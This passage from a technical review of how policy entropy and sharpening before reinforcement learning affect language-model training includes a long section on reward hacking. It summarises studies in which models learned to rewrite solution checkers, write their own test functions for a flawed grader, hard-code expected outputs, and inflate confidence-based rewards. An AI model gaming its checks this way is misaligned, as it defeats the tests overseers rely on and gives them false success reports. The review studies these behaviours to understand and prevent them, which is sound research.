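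Average token entropy doesn't distinguish the branching policy from the noisy policy, although they behave differently. The branching policy uses both methods in 99% of groups of eight responses. The noisy policy never uses method B, and 39% of its responses contain at least one stray token. On a problem that only method B can solve, the branching policy succeeds half the time and the noisy policy never does.

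If a stray token always ruins a solution, 98% of the noisy policy's groups on an ordinary problem contain both passes and failures. GRPO therefore gets plenty of training signal, but only about avoiding stray tokens. As RL removes them, accuracy rises and entropy falls to zero without the policy ever trying another method. Something similar may explain the early collapse in Wu and colleagues' high-entropy models, but it does not explain why their responses got shorter.

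Sharpening would have the same effect sooner. Squaring the token probabilities and rescaling them cuts the noisy policy's chance of a stray token from 39% per response to about one in 800,000. It leaves the branching policy unchanged, because two equally likely options stay equally likely. But if the branching policy had chosen method B only 10% of the time, squaring would have cut that to 1.2%. Sharpening therefore does little harm to alternatives that are about as likely as the favourite, but it makes good alternatives that are already rare much rarer.

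The penalty on unlikely wrong tokens directly tests this explanation, since it acts only on the tail. It did about as well as the low-entropy setting at every size, so lowering the probability of those tokens may account for most of the benefit. Protecting likely alternatives added little by itself, and at 20 billion parameters the model trained that way finished slightly behind the ordinary one.

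### Better-trained models are also more confident

Low entropy can also be a sign that a model knows more. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often each token occurs, so its average loss on new text equals the average entropy of its predictions. If more pretraining lowers the loss from 1.2 to 1.0 nats per token and the model stays calibrated, its average entropy also falls by 0.2 nats.

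Models with lower pretraining loss perform better after RL, at least in chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and fine-tuned them on written-out move sequences. They then ran GRPO on puzzles, rewarding a response only if every move was correct. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and pass@1 after RL was −0.93 with little RL and −0.99 with the most. Models trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The pattern was similar for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

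If the better-trained chess models were also more confident, then confidence was associated with a higher endpoint and faster learning. But making a given model more confident wouldn't necessarily help. Knowledge lowers both loss and entropy in the chess models. Similarly, overtraining lowers entropy and harms later RL in the SFT experiments. Entropy need not be the cause in either case.

When a policy's entropy falls, held-out loss helps show whether the model has learned something or become overconfident. A falling loss suggests learning, while a rising loss suggests that the policy has dropped valid alternatives or become confidently wrong. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that held-out loss ranked SFT checkpoints well.

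More pretraining also did more than RL to expand the range of problems the chess models could solve. RL kept raising pass@1, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly.

A narrow training target can cause problems that can't be seen from accuracy alone. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned a language model on chess before RL. Training the model to directly predict the best move led to effective RL and the strongest play, but after RL its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Training it on sequences of several moves led to comparable play, faithful reasoning and more stable RL.

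### Starting RL before the model is fully trained

If broad policies were always better starting points for RL, early pretraining checkpoints should work well. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. They applied RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL to checkpoints saved during pretraining.

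Direct RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, and from 10 billion tokens onwards it matched SFT followed by RL. But the results before 10 billion tokens depended on the random seed. In one failed run, pass@32 on the test problems got worse even though the training reward looked almost identical to that of a successful run. On harder competition problems, direct RL stayed behind SFT followed by RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining narrowed that gap, but using a model four times as large did not.

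Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. In the usual sequence, SFT raised pass@32 and RL then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that earlier SFT, not RL itself, causes the narrowing that other researchers have reported. Of their findings, this one counts most against a sharp start.

The different baselines explain some of the contrast, because SFT had already produced the gain in pass@32 before RL began. From 10 billion tokens onwards, the two routes ended at about the same pass@32. SFT alone also beat direct RL on pass@8 and pass@32 when it used about 23 solutions per problem instead of one. Bansal and colleagues do not compare the checkpoints by entropy, so their results show more about the variety of the examples than about sharpness.

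Another method in the same study computed an SFT update and an RL update at every step and averaged them. At every checkpoint, it had the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but its pass@1 was lower than that of direct RL or SFT alone. Training may therefore not need to start with only imitation or only exploration, but averaging the updates didn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

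### Training only for confidence

Training a model only to be more confident isolates the effect of sharpening. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, without telling the model which answers were right. One method minimises token entropy directly on the model's own responses. Another uses RL with negative entropy as the only reward.

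A third version rewards each response with the logarithm of its own probability. Under natural policy gradient, a step of size $\eta$ with this reward multiplies each probability by $\pi^\eta$, so the new policy is proportional to $\pi^{1+\eta}$. This is the same temperature change as in the first section, but applied to whole responses and made by training the weights.

The table compares two of the methods with RL on verified answers. RLOO is similar to GRPO and scores each response against the others for the same prompt. The figures are average accuracy on either five mathematics benchmarks or two programming benchmarks.

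| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Eurus-2-7B-SFT, programming | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, verified answers | 42.1% | 25.4% | – |
| RLOO, verified answers | 43.9% | 27.5% | 25.6% |
| Direct entropy minimisation | 40.2% | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| RL with negative token entropy | 42.9% | 27.0% | 19.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that training a model on its own confidence works when that confidence correlates with correctness. On the Qwen model, this method did as well as GRPO. On Llama, it added less than a point, while training on verified answers added six. It also barely helped on a test of predicting individual people's values.

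The gains often didn't last. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three other Qwen models with similar rewards and found that accuracy generally peaked within 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. Some runs collapsed into much shorter responses. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, also became rarer. Qwen2.5-Math was the exception and kept improving. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to stop their RL runs early, so their results would not show a later decline.

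Much of the early gain came from following instructions better. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning improved only a little, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that some Qwen2.5-Math models initially score near zero because they don't follow the instructions. Random rewards can also improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as an earlier section described, so gains on that model are weak evidence that any particular reward works. However, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains after about ten steps on a single unlabelled example. These include gains in a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on text that excluded the test problems, so familiarity with the benchmarks can't explain all of the improvement.

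Zhang and colleagues also found that models with low starting entropy, such as instruction-tuned ones, gained little. We would expect this if most of the benefit of sharpening can be gained only once.

It matters which entropy the training reduces. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups sampled responses by meaning and minimises the entropy over groups. If the grouping compares only final answers, two methods that reach the same answer fall into the same group, so the reward does not favour one over the other. The paper reports that this training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 33.7% to 51.6% on mathematics.

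A developer can also get some of the benefit of sharpening without changing the model's weights, so RL could still start from the unsharpened model. When Agarwal and colleagues lowered entropy only while generating answers, average mathematics accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2.2 points in three instruction-tuned models.

### What separates helpful from harmful sharpening

The immediate effect of sharpening on a prompt depends on whether correct responses tend to be likelier than wrong ones. If sharpening raises every response's probability to a power $\alpha$ and rescales, accuracy $P$ changes at $\alpha = 1$ at the rate

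$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\Big[\mathbb{E}[\ln \pi \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[\ln \pi \mid \text{wrong}]\Big]$$

The averages inside the brackets use the policy's own probabilities. Sharpening can make a policy worse even if it is right most of the time. For example, if 60% of the probability is spread over thousands of correct responses with different wordings, and 40% is on a single wrong response, sharpening moves probability towards the wrong one.

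Correct responses are most likely to be rare on hard tasks. In the chess experiments, RL on easy puzzles mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often promoted correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. Suppose the correct move has a probability of 4%, a wrong one has 60% and twelve others have 3% each. Squaring and renormalizing these probabilities cuts the correct move to 0.4%, and the chance of seeing it in a group of eight samples falls from 28% to 3%. Sharpening is less risky on tasks that a model already solves often, and Aphale and Liu's DeepSeek checkpoints lost half their entropy without finishing worse.

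The length of the RL run determines how much a lost alternative matters. In the three-strategy example, the sharpened policy earns more reward for only about three units of training time. The broad policy then leads for a long time, because it finds the best strategy after 23 units and the sharpened one after 245. The sharpened start could therefore be better for a short run but worse for a longer one. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes how a policy that explores less finds fewer new successes and reinforces a narrower set of behaviours, which can reduce exploration further. But a long run doesn't always favour the broader start, since the low-entropy models in *Diversity or Precision?* improved their position as RL went on. The broader start is favoured when sharpening has made a better strategy rare and the run is long enough for the broad policy to find it.

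## Does a low-entropy start make reward hacking more likely?

Nobody has yet shown that a low-entropy start makes reward hacking more likely. There are theoretical reasons to expect either more or less hacking from a sharp start, and the study that tests the question most directly doesn't show that entropy was the cause. There is better evidence that hacking depends on how often the starting policy produces the exploit and how well it can do the task without it.

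### Two opposed predictions

Sharpening could make reward hacking more likely if it removes a policy's better legitimate methods. The policy would soon reach the limit of the method it has left, and could then score higher only by exploiting a flaw in the reward. But sharpening could also make hacking less likely, because RL reinforces only the responses a policy samples. If sharpening has made an exploit extremely rare, training may end before the policy ever produces it.

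A choice between two strategies shows how large each effect could be. Honest work earns $r$ on average, a hack earns 1, and the policy hacks with probability $h$. Under the exact policy gradient,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{h}{1-h} = 2(1-r)\,h(1-h)$$

The hack's probability $h$ always rises because the hack gets more reward than honest work, but it rises very slowly while $h$ is small. From a small starting probability $h_0$, the hack becomes more likely than honest work after a time of roughly $1/[2(1-r)h_0]$.

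If honest work succeeds 95% of the time in a broad policy but is stuck at 60% in a sharpened one, and both start by hacking 1% of the time, the hack takes over after about 1,080 units of training time in the broad policy and 135 in the sharpened one. This is consistent with the first prediction. But if sharpening also cut the hack's starting probability to 0.1%, the hack would take about 1,270 units to take over the sharpened policy, slightly longer than in the broad one.

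Sharpening makes a hack rarer only if the hack was already unlikely. For example, if a policy works honestly 50% of the time, hacks 2% of the time and otherwise fails, squaring and rescaling these probabilities cuts the hack rate to 0.08%. If the policy instead hacks 40% of the time, with honest work and failure at 30% each, the same operation raises the hack rate to 47%.

### Honest work against a hack in a toy model

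Geodesic simulated this kind of competition with failure as a third option. Honest work earns 0.8 on average, because the simulated model can solve only 80% of its tasks, and the hack earns 1.0, because it always passes. Training with exact gradients leads to the hack when the two start equally likely. If the hack starts suppressed, the policy learns honest work first, because most of the rewarded samples are honest.

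A developer who stopped training at that point would have a well-behaved model. With more training, the hack would still become dominant, because it earns 0.2 more reward than honest work. Once failures have disappeared, the formula above predicts that this takes about 270 units of training time if the policy hacks 1% of the time, 2,500 at 0.1% and 25,000 at 0.01%. Making the hack ten times rarer therefore makes it take about ten times as long to dominate.

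Small batches make the outcome less predictable. In Geodesic's simulations with sampled gradients, some starting policies that did not learn to hack under exact gradients had a chance of sampling the hack early and learning it within the same number of steps. A short run could also easily miss a rare hack, since at a hacking rate of 0.01%, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight samples contains one.

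As in Mei and colleagues' three-action experiment, entropy alone can't predict the result, because swapping the starting probabilities of honest work and the hack leaves entropy unchanged. Geodesic present the model as an aid to intuition and stress that it doesn't prove language models behave this way.

### The most direct experiment

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, tested many developers' assumption that a more conservative start reduces hacking. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. The DPO coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its original distribution. They then ran RL on each version with school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K. The proxy reward was the average score from three small reward models, and the true measure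 was whether the final answer was correct.

The hacking score is based on a "Goodhart gap", which is the proxy reward divided by its starting value, minus the accuracy divided by its starting value. The cumulative score sums this gap over the run, counting only the times when it is positive.

| DPO coefficient $\beta$ | Cumulative hacking score | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
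| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose a causal chain in which conservative training lowers entropy, the narrower policy produces less varied responses, the reward models disagree more about those responses, and RL exploits the disagreement. If this were right, it would strongly support the first prediction.

The entropy measurements don't fit the paper's account, in which the most conservative version's entropy collapses most. Before RL, all three versions had nearly the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82. During RL, the most conservative version's entropy rose by about 0.0025, and the least conservative version's fell by about 0.004. As written, the paper's formula averages entropy over the tokens of the test questions, so it doesn't measure how varied the model's answers are.

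The paper's proof also contradicts its claim that the entropy of DPO's target policy falls as $\beta$ rises. That target is the KL-penalised optimum given earlier, with the original model as the anchor, and the derivation in the appendix concludes that its entropy rises with $\beta$. Neither direction holds in general. Suppose the original model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the reward favours the common response, lowering $\beta$ sharpens the policy. If it favours the rare one, lowering $\beta$ at first makes the two probabilities more equal, which raises entropy.

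The three versions also had different RL settings. The penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint was proportional to the DPO coefficient, so at the same distance from the start, it was 7.7 times as strong for the most conservative version as for the least conservative. Any difference in hacking could come from the RL settings instead of the starting policy.

The hacking score is also hard to interpret. The gap was negative for most of training, so accuracy exceeded the proxy reward on this scale, which is the opposite of what hacking would produce. In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as −3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting value near zero. The formula adds only about 10⁻⁷ to the denominator, so if no answer was correct at the first evaluation, a later accuracy of 36% would become about 3 million. The cumulative score ignores negative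 values, but the same distorted scale affects the positive ones.

Finally, Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation and a p-value below 0.05 from only three points, but three unrelated scores would fall in increasing order one time in six. They acknowledge that a curve fitted to three points is weak evidence and that the result needs testing with more values of $\beta$ and more model families. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that conservative preference training guarantees safe RL, but it doesn't establish that low entropy increases hacking.

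### Does keeping entropy high prevent hacking?

If low entropy caused hacking, rewarding entropy during RL should help prevent it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) tested this on a summarisation task with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It compared an entropy bonus with the usual KL penalty, and looked for runs in which the reward model's score rose while another model's ratings of the summaries fell.

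At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every run with an entropy bonus over-optimised the reward, whatever the size of the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at a twentieth of that rate, and none of its entropy-bonus runs beat the starting model. With a KL penalty, the same model trained stably at 10⁻⁶. The smallest model improved at a lower learning rate, but by about as much with no bonus, so the bonus wasn't what kept it stable.

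The entropy term also moved in an unexpected direction, rising in runs that over-optimised and shrinking in stable ones. This may be because the entropy bonus rewards improbable text, and a reward model is likely to be least reliable on text unlike its training examples. The robustness theorem for maximum-entropy RL doesn't rule this out, because its guarantee is weak when the proxy greatly overrates some responses.

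Çağatan and Akgün mostly ran only one seed per setting, and they describe the link between entropy and over-optimisation as a correlation. They also varied entropy during training rather than in the starting policy. Still, their results make it unlikely that high entropy alone protects against over-optimisation. The KL penalty did better, and it keeps output probabilities close to the starting policy's, including the low probability of strange text.

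### When the reward is the model's own confidence

A policy can hack the confidence-based rewards described earlier by sharpening. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied five such rewards. Its main example rewards a response if its final answer is the most common one among several sampled responses to the same problem.

This reward raises the probability of the majority answer whether or not it is correct. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the most that one update under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ can raise it to is

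$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a majority answer at 40% can rise to 64% after one update, 83% after two and 93% after three. He et al. prove that the policy eventually gives only that answer, provided the majority answer never changes and every update makes some progress.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority vote to determine the reward. At first, accuracy on held-out problems rose as much as it did when the reward was based on correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Entropy fell faster than in training on correct answers. They varied the sampling temperature, the number of updates per batch, the KL penalty and the number of responses, but nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps.

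Training on single problems showed the mechanism more clearly. In 22 of 25 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its top answer was correct. Models also exploited different rewards in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response tended to produce very short answers, while some entropy-based rewards led models to pad their answers with repeated tokens because these are easy to predict.

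Across seven base models, the majority-vote reward became almost useless after anywhere from 34 to 383 steps, depending more on the model than on the settings. Models that took longer to reach that point also tended to gain more from ordinary RL, with improvements on AIME 2024 ranging from 0.4 to 17.1 points. According to He and colleagues, the difference comes from how well each model's confidence matches the correctness of its answers before training.

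Confident mistakes didn't always spread to other problems. Training on 32 or 128 problems never caused a collapse, but training on 512 or more did. In one run, the majority answers to 32 training problems were almost all wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 improved. He et al. suggest that a small training set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from its starting distribution as the one trained on 512.

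These experiments show what happens when confidence no longer predicts correctness and the reward depends on confidence. They provide little evidence about a sharp policy trained against a real verifier, because a confident wrong answer then gets no reward unless the verifier accepts it.

### What the starting policy already favours

When a verifier accepts some wrong answers, RL can preserve how often the starting policy produces these hacks relative to correct answers. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, responses to the same prompt with equal rewards keep their relative proportions, so hacks make up the same share of rewarded responses as before RL. For example, if a policy answers a prompt correctly 40% of the time and gives an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time, hacks make up 20% of its rewarded responses both before and after RL.

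Sharpening the policy before RL amplifies its existing preference between the correct answer and the accepted wrong one, which changes the share of hacks that RL passes on. Squaring the two answers' probabilities cuts the hacks' share of accepted answers from 20% to 6%. If the two probabilities were swapped, squaring would instead raise that share from 80% to 94%.

Real training departs from that optimum because the same weights handle every prompt. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured this effect in a tiny transformer that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. They could calculate the probability of each of the 100 possible answers at every step. For each problem, their verifier accepted the correct product and one chosen wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's overall error rate fixed.

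Before RL, accepted wrong answers made up about 13% of rewarded responses. RL cut that share to 2.5% when every problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the share after RL averaged 16%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and the typical run finished slightly below the starting share. At three times the learning rate, all ten runs with a shared wrong answer finished well above the starting share.

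Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to problems where the verifier rejects the wrong answer. Each rejection lowers that answer's probability, and because the problems share weights, the answer also becomes less likely where the verifier would have accepted it. An exploit that works on only a few problems can therefore disappear even though it earns full reward on them. When they gave each problem its own parameters, sharing the wrong answer across problems made almost no difference. They didn't vary the starting policy's entropy, but they found that an exploit spreads best when the model already tends to produce it on prompts where the verifier accepts it.

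### A few examples can be enough

A starting policy can be prone to reward hacking without visibly doing it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the solution in another. A model could solve the puzzle, change the puzzle to suit its answer, or rewrite the checker to accept anything. A hidden check recorded whether it had solved the original puzzle.

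Only two of eight instruction-tuned models learned to hack when trained directly with RL. The others then went through SFT on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% contained hacks. These models still almost never hacked at the start of RL, but within 100 steps several started exploiting the checker, and two of the larger ones reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not start hacking, even though it was trained on the same examples.

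That comparison changes two things at once, because the first group had no additional SFT. Khalifa and colleagues also ran a cleaner test on three smaller models, using 2,000 SFT examples in each run and varying the share of hacks between 5%, 10% and 20%. A higher share led to earlier hacking in all three models. The Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters reached a final hacking rate of about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, compared with roughly half when the share was 10% or 20%. The Llama model of the same size reached about 80% at all three shares, so the share affected only how early it started hacking.

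SFT also influenced which exploit the models used. One model fine-tuned on the contaminated examples almost always rewrote the checker, while a model that learned to hack through RL alone always changed the puzzle's target number. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0 raised the first model's hacking rate from 85% to 96%, but left the second's at about 60%. Sharpening the output of a policy that already favours a hack can therefore make it hack more often.

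Khalifa and colleagues didn't measure entropy before RL, so their results can't show whether a low-entropy policy with the same rate of hacks would behave differently. The results are still good evidence that rare hacks in the starting policy matter.

### How rare is rare enough?

The second prediction depends on how long an unlikely exploit can stay undiscovered. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models were very slow to learn to exploit it unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. This fits the idea that RL struggles to learn behavior that a policy seldom samples, but the experiments didn't compare sharp and broad starts.

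*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 RL runs of Qwen3 models on coding problems and recorded when hacks first made up at least half of a model's responses. Models that hacked more before RL didn't always reach that point sooner. The same starting policy could reach it at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem.

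Drawing more responses per problem tended to make hacking start earlier. If a policy hacks on 0.1% of attempts, a group of 16 responses contains a hack 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 contains one 6.2% of the time. Larger groups help a narrow policy find both rare legitimate methods and rare exploits.

The most common flaw at the start wasn't always the one that took over. In one environment, models could see a few of the tests. Early on, they often wrote incorrect programs that happened to pass those tests and seldom wrote programs that listed the expected outputs, but the second kind eventually dominated. Deng and colleagues also found that starting with easy problems tended to speed up hacking, perhaps because fewer honest solutions earned reward alongside the exploit once the models reached the hard problems. This agrees with part of the first prediction, that a policy hacks sooner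 when honest work earns little reward, but low entropy is only one reason why honest work might earn little.

### Holding a model to a start that doesn't hack

If a starting policy almost never hacks, a KL penalty towards it should keep hacking rare. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using Qwen3-4B on programming problems. Their flawed grader let the model write its own test function and accepted any program whose function ran without an error. The table gives results under the training system prompt.

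| Training | Hacking rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 49.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 0.2% | 44.2% |

The untrained model never hacked in this evaluation, but plain GRPO produced a model that hacked half the time. It hacked just as often under a system prompt that forbade hacking. RL can therefore find an exploit even when the starting model's hacking rate is too low to observe.

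The KL penalty prevented hacking, but it also prevented much of the learning. Across four system prompts, accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The theory predicts this tradeoff from anchoring, because the penalty makes both rare hacks and rare honest methods harder to learn.

Zhao and colleagues' persona-preserving regularisation therefore trains the model under one system prompt and applies the penalty only to its responses under its default prompt. Both prompts use the same weights, so an exploit learned in training can spread to the default prompt, where the penalty applies. The policy has more freedom under the training prompt. They suggest this discourages the exploit early, before RL has had many chances to reinforce it.

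The hacking results are clear, but the accuracy gains are uncertain. Accuracy after plain GRPO varied by about 6 points between runs, nearly as much as the average gain, and under the default prompt GRPO didn't raise accuracy at all. Zhao and colleagues also didn't report entropy, so their results show that preserving certain behaviour helps, but not that preserving variety does.

### Do dispositions set before RL last?

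A starting policy contains general tendencies as well as specific exploits. Geodesic extended their toy model to a case where an aligned and a misaligned motive produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour elsewhere. Both motives earn the same reward, so whichever starts out more common takes over, as happens with two equally rewarded strategies.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests whether such tendencies persist in a model similar to o4-mini. Before SFT and RL, the researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. A third version skipped this stage. All three then received the same training on mathematics, programming and question answering, with no safety training.

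On multiple-choice questions similar to those in the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. In conversations, the well-behaved and badly behaved versions mostly scored about the same. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, including programming problems it could pass only by cheating, the average alignment scores of all three versions were too close to tell apart.

This result is compatible with Khalifa and colleagues' findings. They used SFT examples that demonstrated a particular exploit, then rewarded that exploit during RL. OpenAI trained on documents describing how AI systems behave in fictional scenarios, then ran RL on other tasks. RL seems more likely to preserve a concrete habit that earns reward than a general attitude that earns nothing extra. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, and that other kinds of documents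 might have a more lasting effect.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares starting policies with the same skill and exploit rate but different entropy. Rescaling one checkpoint's logits, the test suggested earlier for accuracy, wouldn't isolate the effect of entropy here because it would also change the exploit rate.

A better test would fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same problems, with the same number of examples and the same few hacks. One copy would train on honest solutions that all use a single method, and the other on honest solutions that use several. The researchers would then choose checkpoints with matching honest success and hacking rates on each problem, and check that the second copy uses more methods. Countdown-Code would suit this test because its puzzles often have several solutions and its hidden check identifies every hack.

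Both copies would need identical RL, at first without a KL penalty, because the penalty would anchor each copy to a different policy. They would also need many seeds, because hacking begins at different times even between runs of the same recipe. A second pair of checkpoints could have equal variety but different starting rates of hacking. If the narrow copy in the first pair hacked sooner, that would support the idea that losing honest alternatives pushes a policy towards exploits. If only the second pair differed in when hacking began, the starting rate of hacking would matter and entropy would not.

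## Can lost range be preserved or restored?

Several methods slow the loss of range during training, and a few restore some of it afterwards. Most of them give more weight to a good but uncommon response once the policy has sampled it, so they help much less when the starting policy almost never produces that response.

### Changing the fine-tuning loss

In ordinary SFT, cross-entropy pulls up the logit of each observed token at a rate of $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, add a penalty at selected positions:

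$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p + M\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

$M$ is 1 at positions where the model's two most likely tokens have a combined probability below a threshold, and 0 elsewhere. In the main setting, $M$ is 1 at about 30% of positions. The other positions, such as those in fixed phrases and arithmetic results, have few valid alternatives.

The penalty alone is lowest at $p = 0.5$, but the whole loss keeps falling until $p = 1$. Its pull on the logit is $(1+2p)(1-p)^2$, which equals the cross-entropy pull at $p = 0.5$ but is only 28% as strong at 0.9 and 3% as strong at 0.99. SED-SFT therefore slows the last stage of memorisation without reversing it. Oddly, the penalty skips positions where probability is split evenly between two methods, because their combined probability is one.

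Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 20,000 examples, using either ordinary SFT or SED-SFT, and then ran GRPO on about 2,000 problems. After RL, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was higher with SED-SFT, by 2.06 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (37.7% versus 35.7%) and by 1.20 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (57.2% versus 56.0%). Before RL, the SED-SFT checkpoints had scored slightly lower than the ordinary ones.

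The gain depends heavily on the settings. For Llama, applying the penalty to 20% or 50% of positions instead of 30% reduced the gain to less than 0.1 points, and applying it to 80% gave a worse result than ordinary SFT. Two of the eight benchmarks account for more than 60% of the 2.06-point gain.

Chen and colleagues also tested DFT, a loss that multiplies each token's contribution by the probability the model currently gives it. Likely tokens get more weight, which makes them even more likely. On both models, DFT produced the best-scoring checkpoint before RL and the worst after RL.

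*PriFT* breaks this loop by taking each token's weight from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. One version, PriFT-prob, uses the frozen model's probability for the observed token as the weight. The other, PriFT-mass, adds up the probabilities of the observed token and every token that is no more likely, and trains on the observed token only if the total is at least half. If the frozen model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their totals are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so PriFT-mass trains on the observed token only if it is one of the first two.

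The table shows results after the same RL from each starting point, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| SFT method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B pass@16 | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 32.2% | 61.6% | 42.7% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 35.2% | 59.1% | 39.6% | 59.4% |
| PriFT-prob | 38.6% | 66.0% | 46.2% | 70.2% |
| PriFT-mass | 39.0% | 67.2% | 47.7% | 67.6% |

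Both versions of PriFT led to higher accuracy than ordinary SFT, but neither led to a higher pass@16 on Qwen3-8B. On that model, DFT was 13 points ahead of ordinary SFT before RL and 3 points behind after it. This is one of the clearer cases of a sharpening loss improving the starting score but worsening the result after RL, although DFT kept its lead in accuracy on the smaller model.

PriFT protects range the model already has, but it is a poor way to add more. If an example's method opens with a token to which the frozen model assigns 1% probability, PriFT-prob gives that token 1% of the usual weight, and the model barely learns to start that way.

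*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces EKSFT, which goes further by replacing imitation with only an entropy bonus and a KL penalty at positions where the model is most uncertain or has moved furthest from its original distribution. The experiment used 3,000 examples for SFT and 43,000 problems for RL. After both stages, Qwen3-8B reached a pass@1 of 51.1% and a pass@32 of 78.3%, compared with 48.3% and 72.7% after ordinary SFT and the same RL. RL without any SFT reached only 46.6% and 70.1%, so skipping SFT was not the best way to protect exploration in this experiment.

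Skipping the uncertain tokens was not enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues removed the bonus and the penalty, Qwen3-8B's average pass@32 before RL was 67.0%, below the 70.4% it reached with ordinary SFT.

### Showing the model several solutions

A developer can also put variety into the fine-tuning examples. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown puzzles with one, two, four or eight solutions per puzzle. On new puzzles, the model found 47% of the valid solutions after training with one solution per puzzle and 77% after training with eight.

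A GRPO-trained version of the same model found only 27% of solutions, compared with 71% for an SFT model, though its pass@1 was higher, at 43% versus 33%. Zhou and Li's comparison doesn't show how much of the SFT model's extra range would survive RL. Few tasks have a program that can list the solutions, so for other tasks the examples would have to come from people or stronger models.

### Letting rare tokens rise faster

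The simplest remedy during RL is to change the clipping limits. When GRPO makes several updates from one batch, it stops raising a rewarded token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value when the policy sampled the token. This upper limit restrains only the less likely tokens. A token that started at 1% must stop at about 1.2%, but one that started at 90% would have to reach an impossible 108% to hit the limit.

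DAPO raises the upper limit from 20% to 28% and keeps the lower one at 20%. If a token with a 1% probability earns reward in every batch and its probability rises by the maximum each time, it reaches 50% after 22 batches under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The higher limit helps a rare token catch up only if the policy keeps sampling it in successful responses.

Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding can cancel the effect. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to the 16-bit bfloat16 format before it computes the ratio of new to old probabilities. This makes the computed ratio slightly too large on average, so rewarded tokens reach the upper limit too early and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late.

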